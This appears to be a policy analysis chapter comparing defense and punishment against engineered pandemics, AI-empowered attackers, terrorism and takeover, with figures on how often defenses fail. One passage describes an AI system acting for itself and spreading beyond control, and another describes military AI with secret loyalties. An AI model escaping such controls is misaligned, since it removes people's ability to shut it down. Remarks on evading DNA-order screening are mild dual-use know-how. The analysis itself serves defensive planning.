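A defense that stops 95% of attempts may still fail over a long enough period. Suppose that serious attempts come at random times, averaging a per year, and that a fraction f of them get through. Over t years, the chance of at least one success is

1 − e^(−aft)

With one attempt a year, 5% getting through and a period of 20 years, aft is 1 and the chance is about 63%.

| Average attempts per year | Share stopped | Chance of at least one success in 20 years |
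|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 39% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 10% |

Threats of punishment can reduce the number of attempts, and better defenses increase the share stopped. Deterring half of the attempts prevents as many successful attacks as raising the share stopped from 95% to 97.5%. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% cuts the share that gets through by a factor of fifty. To match that, a threat of punishment would have to deter 49 out of every 50 attempts, which is implausible if some of the attackers don't mind being punished.

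Excellent defenses could do more to deter attacks than any realistic threat of retaliation. But each improvement probably costs more than the last, and nobody can confirm that a defense works 99.9% of the time against a kind of attack that has never happened.

One serious attempt a year is also a pessimistic assumption, since the biosecurity experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected few large attacks. If serious attempts came once a decade, defenses that stopped 95% of them would leave about a 10% chance of a successful attack in 20 years.

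### When defenses fail together

The formula treats every attempt as independent, but many attackers may be able to use the same gap. If 19 out of 20 DNA suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who picks one at random is refused 95% of the time, but a buyer who keeps trying will eventually find the one that doesn't screen. Vaccines and drugs have a similar weakness. Esvelt warns that most states, and even some unusually competent small groups, could get around the ones they know about. Defenses that block 95% of the possible methods may therefore stop far fewer than 95% of the attempts.

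A general defense may instead stop everyone. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a country's respirators and emergency plans would work against any airborne disease, and a 5% chance that a flaw would make them fail against every one. Any single attempt still has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 20 years is also only about 5%, and it barely rises if more people try. Punishment adds little, because if the flaw exists, deterring half of the attackers still leaves ten attempts. Realistic tests that found the flaw beforehand would be much more useful.

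Esvelt writes that reliable early warning, combined with respirators that essential workers trust, could make nations "virtually immune" to pandemic agents, provided supply chains can still deliver everything the country needs. That condition is demanding, since a long pandemic could halt much of world trade while irreplaceable machines broke down. He recommends identifying these machines in advance and either storing parts or arranging to make them locally.

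Esvelt also doubts that adequate defenses will reach all of humanity in the near or medium term. He therefore wants well-prepared nations to deter their enemies from using diseases that would also strike poorer countries. Although he is very optimistic about denial, he still sees some need for other kinds of deterrence.

Biberman is much more pessimistic in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. Nuclear weapons come in two main types, but genetically engineered weapons could take countless forms, so a countermeasure designed for one might not work against another. Since an attack might also be invisible or untraceable, she considers such weapons nearly impossible to deter. She sees diplomacy as the remaining option and wants a stronger Biological Weapons Convention with formal verification.

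Her argument is convincing about punishment and vaccines for particular diseases, but less so about general defenses, because a good respirator protects people even when they don't know what is in the air. Arms control also runs into the problem she describes, since biological weapons programs are very hard to monitor. Biberman cites a count of at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories operating, under construction or planned. Only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories had effective oversight of research that could serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. Better oversight would be valuable, but it would need years of cooperation between governments that now accuse one another of biological warfare.

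### AI and the number of attackers

If AI lets more people carry out a serious attack, defenses that fail independently will have to improve just to keep the risk constant. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors abilities that only state programs used to have. They also think biology favors the attacker, because a disease copies itself while defenders have to build and pay for each protection.

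The change is hard to quantify. The Harvard report cites a January 2026 estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. METR's earlier, longer-term analysis found a doubling time of about seven months. Because the tasks were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the estimate shows that AI can take over more of an attacker's planning and computer work, but it doesn't measure how many people could now succeed in a laboratory.

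Biological techniques were already spreading before AI helped. Esvelt cited estimates that other laboratories typically reproduce an advance within one year, undergraduates and others with moderate skills after five, and that high school students can after 12 or 13. An AI system that gives expert advice would probably shorten those delays.

The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold if AI reached certain benchmarks. If the increase came entirely from more attempts, defenses that stop 95% of them would almost certainly fail within 20 years, and even those that stop 99.9% would have about a 10% chance of failing (last two rows of the table).

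AI would mostly add individuals and small groups to the pool of potential attackers, because powerful states could already run biological weapons programs without it. These newcomers would be harder to find and threaten than the attackers governments are used to deterring. A larger pool therefore makes denial more necessary, but also harder to achieve unless the defense is general enough that the number of attackers hardly matters.

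### Do hardened targets stop attacks or move them?

Governments' decades of protecting targets against terrorists provide some evidence of how attackers respond to denial. A would-be attacker who learns of new airport screening may give up, change the plan to avoid it, or choose a target without it, according to University at Buffalo (2025).

Metal detectors at airports are the best-known example. Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism for a 2006 review and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism programs. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, their analysis of five studies of airport security found that tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per unit of time but about seven more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. The total did not change significantly.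 Four of the five studies used no data from after 1988, so the results may not apply to modern airports.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, which analyzed how different kinds of attack rose and fell together over time, found the same pattern at embassies. Fortifying them reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. By contrast, two attempts at punishment, the American "get tough" laws of 1984 and the retaliatory air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

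Later research found less displacement. Israel began building a barrier in the West Bank in 2002 to stop suicide bombers. Because different sections went up at different times, Perry, Apel and colleagues were able to compare attacks and deaths over time and by location in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*. They found that both fell, with little sign of attacks moving elsewhere, and that there were fewer attacks and deaths on the Palestinian side too. In some places, though, attackers switched to more opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

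*Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict* reaches a more cautious conclusion about the same barrier. Israel may tighten security because it expects an attack, which would make the barrier look less effective than it is. To avoid this problem, the study used changes in the barrier's openness that were unrelated to the level of threat. Attacks in Israel were less likely when the barrier was more secure. But they were most likely just after the government eased temporary restrictions on movement, which suggests that the restrictions had only delayed some attacks.

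Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether the security measures that followed September 11, 2001 pushed attacks abroad. Using data from 1994 to 2013, they found that attacks on American targets fell inside and outside the United States. They suggest that most foreign groups hostile to America were busy with conflicts at home and couldn't easily strike far away. Their results can't separate the effect of the security measures from the effects of wars, arrests and surveillance, which all expanded at about the same time.

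The attacks that still took place abroad were more often deadly. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020) found in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* that the share of attacks that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the share rose by 18 percentage points instead of 41. An earlier study covering 1970 to 2001, described in the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?*, found that attacks did not become deadlier at the airports and diplomatic buildings that governments had hardened.

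Hardening targets also makes attacks fail. Among 94 jihadist-inspired attacks attempted in the United States between 1990 and 2018, only 12% of those on unprotected targets failed, compared with more than 80% of those on targets with both guards and physical or electronic security. These figures leave out plots police stopped early, and heavily secured targets may differ from others in other ways, but the gap is large.

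*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) distinguishes between deterring a tactic and deterring terrorism altogether. Metal detectors deterred hijacking, a disappointing result because a bomb can kill as many people. Deterring only the tactic would be much more valuable for civilization-ending attacks, which have few substitutes. If a group gave up on starting a pandemic and planted bombs instead, the defense would have prevented nearly all of the harm.

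Displacement to another disease or country is more worrying. A group that avoided well-protected American airports could release a disease somewhere else, and the disease would still reach the United States. And if some attackers wait, as they seem to have done in Israel, a defense has to continue even after a few quiet years, when budgets are often cut.

### Takeover and infrastructure

Denial of a takeover mostly means dividing power so that no one can seize all of it, because no equipment protects people from a takeover the way a respirator protects them from a disease. A government can buy military AI from several developers, have outside experts inspect it for secret loyalties, and keep enough human soldiers and officials that a coup would still need their help.

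Someone who wants to rule the world has to overcome every independent center of power. If each of the nine nuclear states had a 20% chance of holding out, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%. If all nine had come to depend on the same compromised AI system, that chance could be as low as 20%. Variety among these systems is therefore a defense in itself, and it would gradually disappear if every army bought the best system available.

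Denial and punishment are hard to separate in a takeover. A missile submarine that the attacker can't find threatens retaliation, and the takeover is also incomplete while the submarine survives. It makes little sense to ask whether denial would be enough without punishment when the same forces provide both.

Denial against an AI system acting for itself has to come before the system spreads, because RAND's study found no reliable way to stop one afterwards. Until then, developers can restrict its access to money, computers and weapons, and keep the ability to shut it down. These controls are useful, but how long people can enforce them depends on how quickly AI improves.

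Denial is clearly possible for infrastructure, and much of it is ordinary engineering. Spare transformers, separate networks, manual controls and stocks of food make sabotage less damaging. Repair crews help too, because an attacker who wants a permanent collapse fails if power is restored in a week.

Protection against one kind of attack can increase exposure to another. Esvelt suggests running some essential systems remotely during a pandemic so that workers don't infect one another, but each remote connection gives hackers another possible way in. Threats of punishment can do more against worldwide sabotage than against a pandemic, because few attackers other than a powerful state could carry out such sabotage.

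### How denial and punishment support each other

Punishment works best on states, which are also the attackers most able to defeat a defense. Suppose again that there is one attempt a year on average, half from states and others who can be deterred and half from zealots. Defenses stop 99% of the zealots' attempts but only 90% of the first group's, because the first group has more resources. Without a threat of punishment, the chance of at least one success in 20 years is about 67%. If a threat deters nine out of ten attempts by the first group, the chance falls to 18%.

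Denial can in turn help retaliation by keeping the retaliator alive, which would make premise 2 false. A country that had protected its soldiers, detectives and power workers might well survive an attack that destroyed its neighbors. In the race between investigation and collapse, suppose investigators take two years on average to name the attacker. If the government lasts six months on average, they have a 20% chance of finishing before it collapses. If protective equipment lets it last five years on average, their chance is 71%. A nation that had prepared as Esvelt advises could then punish an attack on countries that had not prepared.

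Threatening nuclear retaliation can also weaken denial. Early warning depends on governments reporting outbreaks and sharing samples, and a government that fears a nuclear response has a reason to hide a laboratory accident. Parthemore and Weber's combination of strong defenses and conventional threats reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The threat of arrest can make up for gaps in a defense. In the example of the 20 DNA suppliers, a buyer who keeps trying will always reach the careless one if refusals have no consequences. If each refusal instead carries a 10% chance of arrest before the next order, and the buyer tries the suppliers in random order, the chance of reaching the careless supplier is only about 44%.
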